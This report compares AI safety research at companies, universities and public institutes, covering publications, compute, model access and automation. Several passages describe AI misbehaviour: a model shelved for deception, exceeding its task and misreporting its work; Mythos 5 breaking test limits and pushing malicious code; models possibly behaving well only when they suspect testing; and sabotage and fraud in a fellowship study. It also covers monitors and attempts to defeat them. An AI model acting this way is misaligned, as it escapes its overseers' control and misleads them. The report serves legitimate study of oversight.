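Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect the risks of AI in use. Their figures support nearly the same criticism of universities, because companies would have published only about 26 more papers in five years if they had matched the academic share. Keyword searches also miss papers that use other words, and a company may study how people use its models without publishing the results.

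Whether the companies' emphasis is a fault depends on which risks matter most. Strauss and colleagues, who consider the danger of AI causing a global catastrophe speculative, blame the emphasis on commercial incentives and on the influence of people who worry about such a catastrophe. Someone who thinks losing control of AI is the greatest danger could conclude from the same figures that the companies chose the right subjects.

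### What citations show

The companies' papers on generative AI had an average of 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. On safety and reliability alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. Among the companies, only Google DeepMind published more safety papers than any single university.

Citations show which papers other researchers notice and build on, so the companies have a lot of influence over the field. But citations don't show that company research is better or more original. Researchers often cite the paper behind a popular model because they used the model. Companies also choose what to publish, and unpublished work can't lower their average citation count. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that citations don't measure originality, since a company can earn them by refining an idea that began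 in a university.

Citation totals can also depend on a few papers. The dataset lacks citation counts for OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. Adding them would raise OpenAI's total of 17,709 by nearly three quarters. The sample leaves out nonprofits and government institutes, so it can't show whether they choose their subjects any better.

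### Subjects that companies have reason to neglect

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams looked more closely at incentives. They collected 80 papers on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about making better use of human feedback in training, 24% about interpretability, 13% about robustness and 11% about testing for dangerous abilities.

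One group of researchers asked whether research on each safety subject would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations, or make its models more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback does well on these criteria because it made chatbots more helpful, although researchers first developed it as a safety technique.

Delaney and colleagues identified three subjects on which companies had published little and had no growing reason to publish more. The first was "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it. The second was the safety of interactions among many AI systems, and the third was safety by design, such as mathematical proofs that a system will behave in certain ways. They warned that progress on these subjects might be slow without outside funding.

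Delaney and colleagues were too pessimistic about model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. OpenAI's 2025 study of emergent misalignment, for example, used such models. Delaney and colleagues also found no company papers on controlling AI systems that might be misaligned, but they correctly expected that this subject wouldn't stay neglected. Companies now have AI agents doing real work, which gives them a practical reason to monitor the agents, though a count of papers would miss this monitoring. According to IT Home's *Anthropic: Claude Now Leads 26% of Internal AI R&D Work* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August 2026 and found that its monitoring system had blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and human reviewers check the 50 or so most worrying.

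The same problem affects a newer count, Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, which runs to 2025. Finke had a language model classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers. Safety's share appeared to be falling steeply at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI, contrary to the companies' reputations. But one reader pointed out that Finke had left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog. Another objected that the companies keep most of their language model research secret, while DeepMind freely publishes its work in other sciences. Safety's share of publications therefore depends heavily on what else a company is willing to publish.

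### Competition for compute

A safety researcher at a company can use its chips only if managers assign some to safety. OpenAI made the best-known promise to do this in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to its new Superalignment team. The team's job was to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The pledge didn't cover chips that OpenAI bought later, so if the company's compute grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the new total.

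The team seems not to have received even the compute it was promised. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people, that the team never got anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

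Safety researchers compete with capability researchers and customers for the same chips. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models this competition mathematically. Gan assumes a hypothetical company that starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers.

Gan also assumes that extra safety compute has diminishing returns:

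speed of safety learning = ½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)

Here s is safety's share of compute, and the first half stands for learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as studying how released models behave. Doubling the share from 5% to 10% makes safety researchers learn only about 21% faster. Capability research has diminishing returns too. If the company halves capability research's share, development that would have taken 18 months takes about 22.

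Gan's scenario begins with a 75% chance of losing control of AI, a figure he takes from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Moving compute from customers to safety, and using more of it early, lowers the chance to 51%. These percentages follow from the scenario's assumptions, so they are not evidence of the actual risk.

Gan's analysis of who should give up the compute is more useful. Taking chips from customers reduces the services they get now, while taking chips from capability research delays better models for everyone. Taking them from research does less harm once research uses more than about 64% of the company's compute, because a larger research program is hurt less by losing one percentage point. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing shows that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers.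 Gan says these figures mean extra safety compute should come from capability research. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be below his threshold.

In Gan's model, a regulator divides the compute and the company has no goals of its own. In a real company, executives divide the compute, knowing that customers bring in money now and better models will bring in money later. Safety research is much less directly connected to revenue.

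Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That is less than the roughly 9% in Gan's imaginary company, where safety gets 5 of the 55 percentage points that go to research. The estimate covers a single week and relies on rough labels. According to IT Home, Anthropic also cautions that the share doesn't measure total effort, because safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model. The caution is fair, since direct preference optimisation needed only small models, but Leike's complaint shows that some safety teams do run short of compute.

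Outsiders can't yet check such figures. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let independent evaluators inside the company to monitor the figures. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company record the chip-hours, user and purpose of every job, and publish how much computing went to capability research. They think a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Deciding what counts as safety research may be the hardest part, because much of it also makes models more useful.

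### Changing a product or stopping a release

Safety staff at a company can change its products, as Kutasov and colleagues did at Anthropic with their training methods. An academic with an equally good method would have to persuade a company to try it.

Safety staff can also help to stop a release. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was too deceptive and would go beyond what people had asked of it without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured staying within its authorised task and reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

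This is good evidence that internal safety tests can make a leading company cancel a product launch. Academics could have designed similar tests, but they couldn't have cancelled the launch. Gan reports that Anthropic likewise says in its filing that it has delayed releases and limited early access so that its safety measures could keep up.

This doesn't show that safety staff could stop every release. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold it back. The commercial loss was also limited, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but that harmed other people, or harmed the customers too slowly for them to notice. Strauss and colleagues found few papers on these kinds of risk.

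After a company cancels a model's release, its staff may still use the model. Jain said OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company as well, but outsiders can't easily check whether they are.

### Limits on publication

Companies have some good reasons to keep safety research private. Delaney and colleagues note that attackers may learn how to get around a safeguard by reading a paper about it, and that a method that makes models safer may also help a competitor make them more capable. But secrecy can also hide results that would embarrass the company, and outsiders can't tell why a company withheld a particular result.

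In April 2025 Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the Financial Times that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter review of papers and a six-month delay for generative AI papers it considered strategic. One current employee told them that DeepMind had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on a rival. A person close to the company denied that it blocks papers about security flaws. Finke reports second-hand that safety researchers at DeepMind have found it harder to get resources or permission to publish.

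The publication counts partly fit these reports. Strauss and colleagues found that DeepMind published far fewer papers on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023. But output also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which had no such policy, so secrecy probably explains only part of DeepMind's drop.

Companies can also limit what outsiders publish after giving them access. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to remove any information that wasn't already public. It let METR publish its main conclusions about risk, but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose the removals, so readers know that evidence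 is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it showed.

### What departures show

Some safety researchers have left companies because of these pressures. When Leike resigned from OpenAI, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for very advanced AI, left in October 2024 partly because the limits on what he could publish had become too restrictive for him. He thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write OpenAI's. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote in his resignation letter that people there constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most.

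Vox reported in May 2024 that departing OpenAI staff also risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to disparage the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. Until then, the lack of public complaints from former staff was poor evidence that they had no complaints.

Departures are hard to interpret because staff who are content rarely announce it. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, left in August 2024 to focus on alignment. He said that he was not leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders were committed to alignment. Both he and Leike went to Anthropic, so they evidently still thought a company was the best place for their research. Their moves are stronger evidence about how companies differ than about companies in general.

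### Incentives in universities

Academics can usually publish what they like, but they have to publish. Chesterman and Loy (2026), both at the National University of Singapore, argue in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that university rankings strengthen the pressure to produce many papers instead of good ones. AI makes this worse by making papers much easier to write, and reviewers can't keep up. Chesterman and Loy want universities to base hiring and promotion on sound and repeatable work. They also point out that universities depend on funders with their own interests, and that the US government has used research money to put political pressure on universities.

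The need to publish affects what university researchers study. Delaney and colleagues suggest that interpretability suits universities because it doesn't require the largest models and readily produces papers. Other necessary safety work produces fewer papers, such as repeating old tests on each new model, maintaining the software that runs them, and checking whether a published safeguard still works a year later. A doctoral student who spent three years on this work might do a lot of good but have few publications to show when applying for academic jobs.

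Academic projects are often short too. A grant typically lasts a few years, and students do much of the work, then take their knowledge of the code with them when they graduate. The main machine-learning conferences have deadlines several times a year, which favours questions that a small group can answer in months. Review takes more months, and by then the companies may have replaced the model the paper studied. A professor with a permanent post can in principle spend ten years on a question with no commercial value, which few company researchers could do, but each part of the work still requires money and students.

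Academic culture can also discourage research on very advanced AI. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025, about whether AI could take over AI research and then improve itself faster and faster. Nine of the researchers were academics, and eleven worked, or had worked, at frontier companies.

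All the participants then working at frontier companies said they regularly discussed this at work and their leaders encouraged it. The academics had often given it little thought. One doctoral student said anyone who raised the subject in a university risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor said scepticism was part of academic culture, in which people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. A company researcher said academics feared losing funding if they talked about it, though this was an outsider's impression.

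The two groups also disagreed about how much progress depends on new ideas. Most of the company researchers thought that steadily improving existing methods could automate AI research, while academics more often expected obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. People's views on whether AI development is mainly engineering may therefore depend partly on where they work. Those who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join a company, where they see each new model early. Some participants also noted that companies have a reason to exaggerate, because they need to impress investors.

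Field and colleagues did not choose their participants at random. They invited 182 people, and 25 accepted. They found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations. One researcher interpreted the interviews, with some help from Claude. The study is therefore better evidence that these attitudes exist than of how common they are.

Company researchers have since proved closer to right, at least on speed. By August 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading about 26% of the company's AI research and development, based on Claude's own ratings. Academics who had dismissed this possibility would have had little reason to prepare for it. But scepticism is useful when only the company making a claim can check it, so safety research benefits from having people who don't share the companies' outlook.

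### The dispute over academia's contribution

People who work on AI safety have long disagreed about how much universities contribute. In a 2020 post on the EA Forum, *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Gavin Leech argued that they contributed far more than most readers thought. The forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI. The movement had few safety researchers of its own, even compared with a single academic subfield. He argued that ordinary AI research overlaps with work on the safety of current systems, which overlaps with work on the safety of future ones. Even if only a small part of academic research was relevant, it could add up to a lot, and he expected it to grow.

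Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who later joined DeepMind, disagreed in the replies. He found the comparison difficult, but said he would much rather have the small community's previous ten years of safety work than everything other researchers had contributed.

Strauss and colleagues counted 795 university papers, which fits Leech's prediction of growth but doesn't address Shah's objection about relevance. Many of those papers concern bias, privacy or accuracy, and someone worried mainly about losing control of AI might think few of them help. Direct preference optimisation, which companies adopted from Stanford, is a better example for Leech's argument.

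Leech and Shah were also comparing communities more than institutions. Shah had done safety research as a doctoral student at a Berkeley centre founded to study how to keep advanced AI under human control. Some of the small community whose work he preferred were already at universities, so his preference was not an argument for moving safety research out of them.

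## How researchers outside the companies get computing power and access to models

Researchers outside the companies don't have enough chips, which more money can fix. They also can't look inside closed models unless the companies allow it or a law requires it.

### The computing gap

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that Epoch AI found none from a university. These figures show who builds the best-known models, not who does useful research. A 2024 survey of academic AI researchers measured access to computing power more directly. The typical respondent could use about four GPUs (the usual chips for AI) at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting more in the cloud. The survey's figures are rough because Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University, who ran it, heard from only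 50 researchers at 35 institutions.

Allen and Taufer's newer figures cover funding for all computing research in the United States. Median research spending in departments that grant doctorates rose by about half between 2020 and 2025, but in the final year the growth came mostly from the richest departments. Spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending in the poorest quarter barely changed. The National Science Foundation (NSF) made about 20% fewer new grants in its 2025 financial year, and the share of applications it funded fell from 26% to 19%.

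The compute used to train notable models has been doubling about every five months. A research group that kept the same chips throughout a student's five-year doctorate would fall behind by a factor of about 4,000.

Companies also pay much better. In Communications of the ACM's *Is AI Security Work Best Done In Academia or Industry?*, Purdue University computer scientist Saurabh Bagchi puts the salary of a Google DeepMind research scientist at $150,000 to $250,000. A doctoral student at a leading American university gets $25,000 to $35,000. Bagchi thinks universities still attract enough talented people early in their careers, because students will accept low pay to learn.

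### What one university cluster can do

Suppose a university department owns 32 H100 chips, eight times as many as the typical survey respondent could use. The models for *Alignment Pretraining* took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP and 20,000 chip-hours each, which works out at 3.2 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip, or about a third of the theoretical maximum. At that speed, three kinds of safety study would take roughly this long:

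| Study | Training compute (FLOP) | Chip-hours | With 32 chips | With 4 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrain a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens | 2.3 × 10^22 | 20,000 | 26 days | 7 months |
| Fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter open model on 50 million tokens | 2.1 × 10^19 | 18 | 35 minutes | 5 hours |
| Train a sparse autoencoder on one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model | 1.9 × 10^19 | 17 | 30 minutes | 4 hours |

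The pretraining study is feasible but slow. The team needs several models to compare, and training four would occupy the whole cluster for three and a half months. If eight groups shared the cluster equally, each would have four chips and would need seven months to train a single model.

For fine-tuning, memory is a bigger obstacle than time. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because the software stores the parameter, the direction in which to change it, and running averages from earlier steps. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 1.1 terabytes. The full cluster has 2.6 terabytes, but four chips have only 0.32. A group with four chips can still use LoRA, a common shortcut that freezes the original parameters, which take up 0.14 terabytes, and trains a small set of extra ones.

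In the interpretability study, the researchers first run a billion tokens through the model and record the activity in one layer, which takes 2 × 8 billion × 1 billion = 1.6 × 10^19 operations. They then train a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features on those records, which takes another 3 × 10^18. Training one for each of the model's 32 layers would take the cluster about three hours in total. Storage may be more of a problem, since the records for a single layer fill about 8 terabytes.

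These estimates assume that everything works the first time. Researchers usually need many runs, and chips rarely run efficiently without a good engineer to look after them. But a university cluster is still easily big enough for a lot of fine-tuning and interpretability research. It is too small for large-scale reinforcement learning. Training Grok 4 on this cluster would take about 1,500 years. The reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, DeepSeek's experimental reasoning model, took about 101,000 chip-hours, which would be more than four months on this cluster, and the model wouldn't fit in the cluster's memory during training.

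### Public computing, fellowships and grants

Governments give researchers time on public computers. In the United States, Allen and Taufer report that a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. Anthropic spent about that much on computing and infrastructure every eight hours in the third quarter of 2026, but the award pays for an operations centre, so its size doesn't show how much computing power researchers will get.

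An older NSF programme, ACCESS, gives small allocations quickly and large ones after competitive review. It has served more than 2,000 institutions, but its current funding ends in 2027. Researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three quarters of the computing time on such national resources from 2014 to 2023, so researchers with the fewest chips of their own have benefited less from public computing.

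Europe has some much larger public machines. JUPITER, at Jülich in Germany, has about 24,000 chips similar to the H100, and Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has 5,448. The pretraining run in the table would take less than four hours on all of Isambard-AI. Nobody gets the whole machine for long, because safety researchers share it with people working on medicine, climate and much else. Researchers also have to apply in advance and say what they need, which suits a planned pretraining run better than weeks of trying things out. Public computing doesn't give them access to closed models.

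Companies also offer help. Anthropic's fellowship programme for safety researchers has offered a stipend and about $15,000 a month for computing. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that is enough to run eight H100s continuously, twice what the typical academic in the survey had. However, earlier calls for applications described projects that use open models and public interfaces, so a fellowship doesn't necessarily include access to Claude's parameters.

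Fellows can still publish unflattering results about the company that funds them. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud. The study began partly as a fellowship project, and its researchers came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and two other organisations. But a company that chooses the fellows and supplies their mentors will influence what they study, and a fellowship may not help much with subjects that companies neglect.

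Government grants leave researchers more independent of the companies. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the first 60 grants from its Alignment Project, which funds alignment research and had raised £27 million in total. If these 60 projects received all of that money, the average grant would be £450,000, which could pay for a small team for two or three years but not for many large training runs.

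### Open models

For most outside researchers, the most useful form of access is a model they can download. They can record its internal activity, remove parts of it, fine-tune it to misbehave and publish everything they did, without asking the developer. Another group can check the work on the same model years later. Bagchi argues the same for academic research on AI security, and adds that researchers should check the licence if they plan commercial use.

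Open models are also fairly close to the frontier. In mid-2026 AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In a separate test with its American counterpart, AISI found that a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, also trailed the leading closed American models. These results cover only cybersecurity, and the gap may differ for other skills. The comparison also uses release dates, so it understates how far outsiders are behind the staff of a company that is testing its next model.

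The delay matters little for some questions, such as how fine-tuning changes a model's values. A model's size can be a bigger obstacle. Just running DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, takes more memory than four chips have. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an NSF-funded project led by Northeastern University, hosts large open models so that researchers can inspect or alter their internal activity remotely.

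Most developers of open-weight models release the finished parameters but not the training data. A researcher who finds an unwanted behavior in such a model can't check the data to see whether the model learned it from pretraining text or later training. Fully open projects also publish the data, the code and intermediate versions of the model. The nonprofit EleutherAI did this in 2023 for Pythia, a set of models with up to 12 billion parameters, and saved 154 versions of each during training. The Allen Institute for AI did it in 2025 for Olmo 3, which has up to 32 billion parameters.

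With those materials, researchers can see when a behaviour first appeared and which documents the model had just been trained on. They can also start from an intermediate version and repeat only the last part of training with different text. The mid-training stage of the smaller Olmo 3 model used about 100 billion tokens. Repeating it would take the 32-chip cluster less than five days, compared with 26 days for the pretraining run in the table. The main drawback is that fully open models are smaller and less capable than the best open-weight ones, and their developers do less of the reinforcement learning that now shapes frontier models.

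### Paid access and the risk of testing without permission

Anyone with a credit card can test most closed models, and some companies also sell fine-tuning, which was enough access for Truthful AI to discover emergent misalignment. But companies usually show customers only a summary of a reasoning model's chain of thought, and a researcher can't always tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter.

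The company can also withdraw the model. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut off Codex, a code-writing model that researchers had used in about a hundred papers. Nobody outside OpenAI could then have repeated the experiments in those papers. After complaints, OpenAI kept Codex available to researchers who applied.

Testing can also be legally risky. Safety researchers often try to bypass a model's safeguards, which companies' terms of use usually forbid. A company could close the researcher's account or, in principle, sue. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a legal and a technical "safe harbour". Under the legal one, companies would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and responsibly report what they find. Under the technical one, companies would not suspend these researchers' accounts, and an independent body, such as a university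 or the NAIRR, could decide who qualifies. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

American law only partly protects these researchers. Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main computer-crime law. Companies can still sue, however, and the policy may not cover someone testing a chatbot for bias or deception. In 2024 the US Copyright Office refused to exempt AI testers from the rules against circumventing digital locks, partly because it doubted that those rules were the obstacle to their work.

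The European Union went further in its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their riskiest models, and not to retaliate legally or technically against evaluators who follow certain rules. The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. Each company that signs still has a good deal of control over access, because it judges which evaluators are qualified and how many are adequate.

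### Structured access

Outsiders can also study a closed model more deeply under agreed conditions. Toby Shevlane, then a researcher at Oxford, called this structured access in 2022. The company keeps the parameters on its own computers and lets the researcher do specific things, such as read the full chain of thought, turn off filters, fine-tune the model, or run a program that records its internal activity. In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need this kind of access because a tester who sees only a model's answers can easily miss hidden flaws and usually can't explain the ones they find.

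These arrangements are technically possible, since the National Deep Inference Fabric already offers something similar for open models. Companies worry that enough detailed output would let someone copy a model or infer how they trained it, and their staff have to spend time supporting each outside researcher. Companies have given deep access to a few organisations they trust rather than to anyone who applies.

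Usage data is harder still to share because it contains people's private conversations. As a partial substitute, Wenting Zhao and colleagues gave people free use of a chatbot based on OpenAI's models and, with their consent, collected a million conversations for WildChat, a dataset published in 2024. But people who agree to this aren't typical users and may not discuss what worries them most, so the dataset can't show how often a commercial chatbot misleads or harms its customers. EU law already requires very large online platforms to give approved researchers data for studying certain risks, and lawmakers could extend this requirement to chatbots.

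### Government institutes and nonprofits

Government institutes and nonprofits don't sell frontier models, and their staff don't need to publish papers regularly to keep their jobs. They can spend months building a test and then repeat it on each new model, which is useful work that earns academics little credit.

AISI is the best-known example. The British government set it up in 2023, and it is now part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its researchers have tested models before release, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. According to AISI, they have also tried to defeat the monitors that companies use on their own AI agents. AISI has research agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It also publishes much of its testing software, so a university group can run some of the same tests on open models.

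Nonprofits can sometimes get more access to a company's internal information. METR's 2026 agreement with Anthropic to investigate four security incidents covered transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information with METR. METR had earlier reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk from its models, using evidence that the company hadn't published. Anthropic reports that METR agreed with it about the level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence.

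These organisations have weaknesses too. They are small, they compete for engineers with companies that pay far more, and governments change their priorities. A nonprofit that falls out with a developer may lose the access that makes its work valuable, which gives it a reason to soften its public criticism.

### Two analyses of the same test

In July 2026, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cybersecurity test and discovered that models had gone beyond the limits of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for the most serious case. AISI and Anthropic shared their findings but analysed the model's behaviour separately, and both published in October.

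Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) wrote *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* for AISI with access that no ordinary customer gets. They could read every model's full chain of thought and turn off the filters that block cyberattacks. A few researchers at each organisation saw the complete records of the test, while a larger group saw versions without sensitive information.

The researchers stopped the recorded run at important points and edited the model's summary of its earlier work. They then let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it directly about its situation. By changing facts in the summary, they could test which information affected the model's decisions. They also built 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI through them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the most serious prohibited step in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in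 32%, and Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. An independent body was well placed to make this comparison because rival companies don't normally show each other their models' full reasoning.

But Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't say why the newer Anthropic models did better. These models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, so they may have been more careful only when they thought they were being watched. The AISI team suspected that training had rewarded Mythos 5 too strongly for finishing tasks, but it had no information about that training and called its evidence relatively indirect.

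Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the same test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic's assessment also found that Mythos 5 behaved worst and newer models behaved much better, but suggested that improved alignment training may have helped.

Anthropic could investigate that explanation because it trains the models. A month earlier, it had studied the four incidents that METR is also investigating, examining Mythos 5's internal activity and looking through training data going back to the Claude 4 models. It had also added more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning and found that the resulting model did less of the biased reasoning seen in the incidents. Outsiders couldn't have run that experiment on Claude. The result supports Anthropic's explanation,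 though it doesn't rule out AISI's concern about models that recognise tests. Even with this access, Anthropic found no single root cause.

The September study also shows why a developer benefits from outside scrutiny. In July Anthropic had described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept saying in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that this reasoning was biased and that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. While gathering material for METR, staff also found relevant transcripts that Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 had missed, including one of the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

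AISI designed the July test and let the models use the internet, so it isn't a neutral observer either. A third-party review is useful here too, and AISI is giving METR the transcripts for one.

### Goodwill, security and possible remedies

AISI gets its access through voluntary agreements with the developers, CTech reports. Citing the Financial Times, Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that in September 2026 Anthropic for the first time released a model, Mythos 5.1, without submitting it to AISI beforehand. AISI had no legal power to require Anthropic to submit it.

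Anthropic initially limited the model to American organisations and said it was working with the US government to expand access. Over the summer, the government had temporarily banned exports of an earlier generation, so a company avoiding scrutiny is too simple an explanation. AISI did get the model later, since Järviniemi and colleagues included it in their comparison. But a test after release can't delay the release, and a foreign government can interrupt a British institute's access as easily as a company can.

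Companies have real security reasons for limiting access. Outside testers often need to remove a model's safeguards to learn what it can do, so a mistake in their setup can harm other people. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran its tests with open internet access and some safety filters off. The four incidents Anthropic studied happened in test environments that an outside partner had built and misconfigured. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic has set requirements for partners who run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

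Open models carry a different risk, because nobody can recall them and users can train away their safeguards. Some developers try to prevent misuse by removing dangerous material from the pretraining data. AISI tested this on open protein models in October 2026 and found that it worked, but that fine-tuning might undo it. Researchers need to be able to modify models to make discoveries like this, and someone planning to misuse a model needs the same freedom.

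Structured access reduces the danger of theft, since the parameters never leave the company, but the company can still choose which researchers get access. METR's eight-week agreement with Anthropic, for example, can continue only if both sides agree, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs. The independent body that Longpre and colleagues propose would take the choice of researchers away from the companies. The EU's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model for evaluation and appoint independent experts to carry it out.

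Even with legal access, researchers might not be able to publish frankly, because companies could still object to what they wanted to reveal. Bagchi, in Communications of the ACM, considers the freedom to speak openly the greatest advantage of academic security research. He cites Nicholas Carlini, a well-known security researcher who left Google DeepMind in 2025, though Carlini went to Anthropic rather than a university.

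Stricter security would also favour large organisations. AISI and METR can afford isolated computers and staff to monitor them, but a professor with two students probably can't. Unless a public body provides secure facilities that small groups can share, most academics will have to keep working on open models, even if the law gives them a right to study closed ones.

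## What changes when AI systems do the engineering

A professor with two students could never afford the engineers that a large experiment needs. AI agents now do much of that work. These are models that write, run and repair code for hours or days with little help, and the companies that build them rent them to almost anyone. This weakens one reason for doing safety research inside the companies, because good engineering is now less scarce outside them. But the companies get the strongest agents first and have the most chips to run them on, so automation could leave them further ahead.

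### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. It reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, while engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work. The percentage depends on what counts as code. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share at over 80% of production code, and over 90% when scripts and experimental code were included.

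A share of code is also poor evidence of how much faster the research goes. By Anthropic's count, each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and over 45 times as much in the third. It's hard to believe that engineers got more than five times as much useful work done in the third quarter as in the second. A commenter on an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa noted that if half of the job is something other than coding, and engineers can't skip it, faster coding should at most double the amount of code. A much larger rise suggests that people now write code for things that weren't worth the trouble before, such as testing many more ideas and throwing most of them away.

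Anthropic's other well-known figure, that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August, rests on Claude's own ratings. According to IT Home, Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude then rated each kind from 0 (no AI) to 5 (AI alone). The scale comes from Epoch AI, which had used it in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* to rate more than sixty research tasks.

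Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction and people only supervise. It led under 1% of the work in February. By August it at least collaborated on more than 90%, but did none of it entirely alone. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) explains that Anthropic watches for the move from collaborating to leading because an AI that leads makes more of the important decisions, such as the direction of the research. But it's hard to tell from an inventory of tasks which ones mattered. If a researcher chooses an experiment and Claude carries out the fifty steps it takes, Claude leads most of the work, although the researcher's choice may have determined how valuable that work was.

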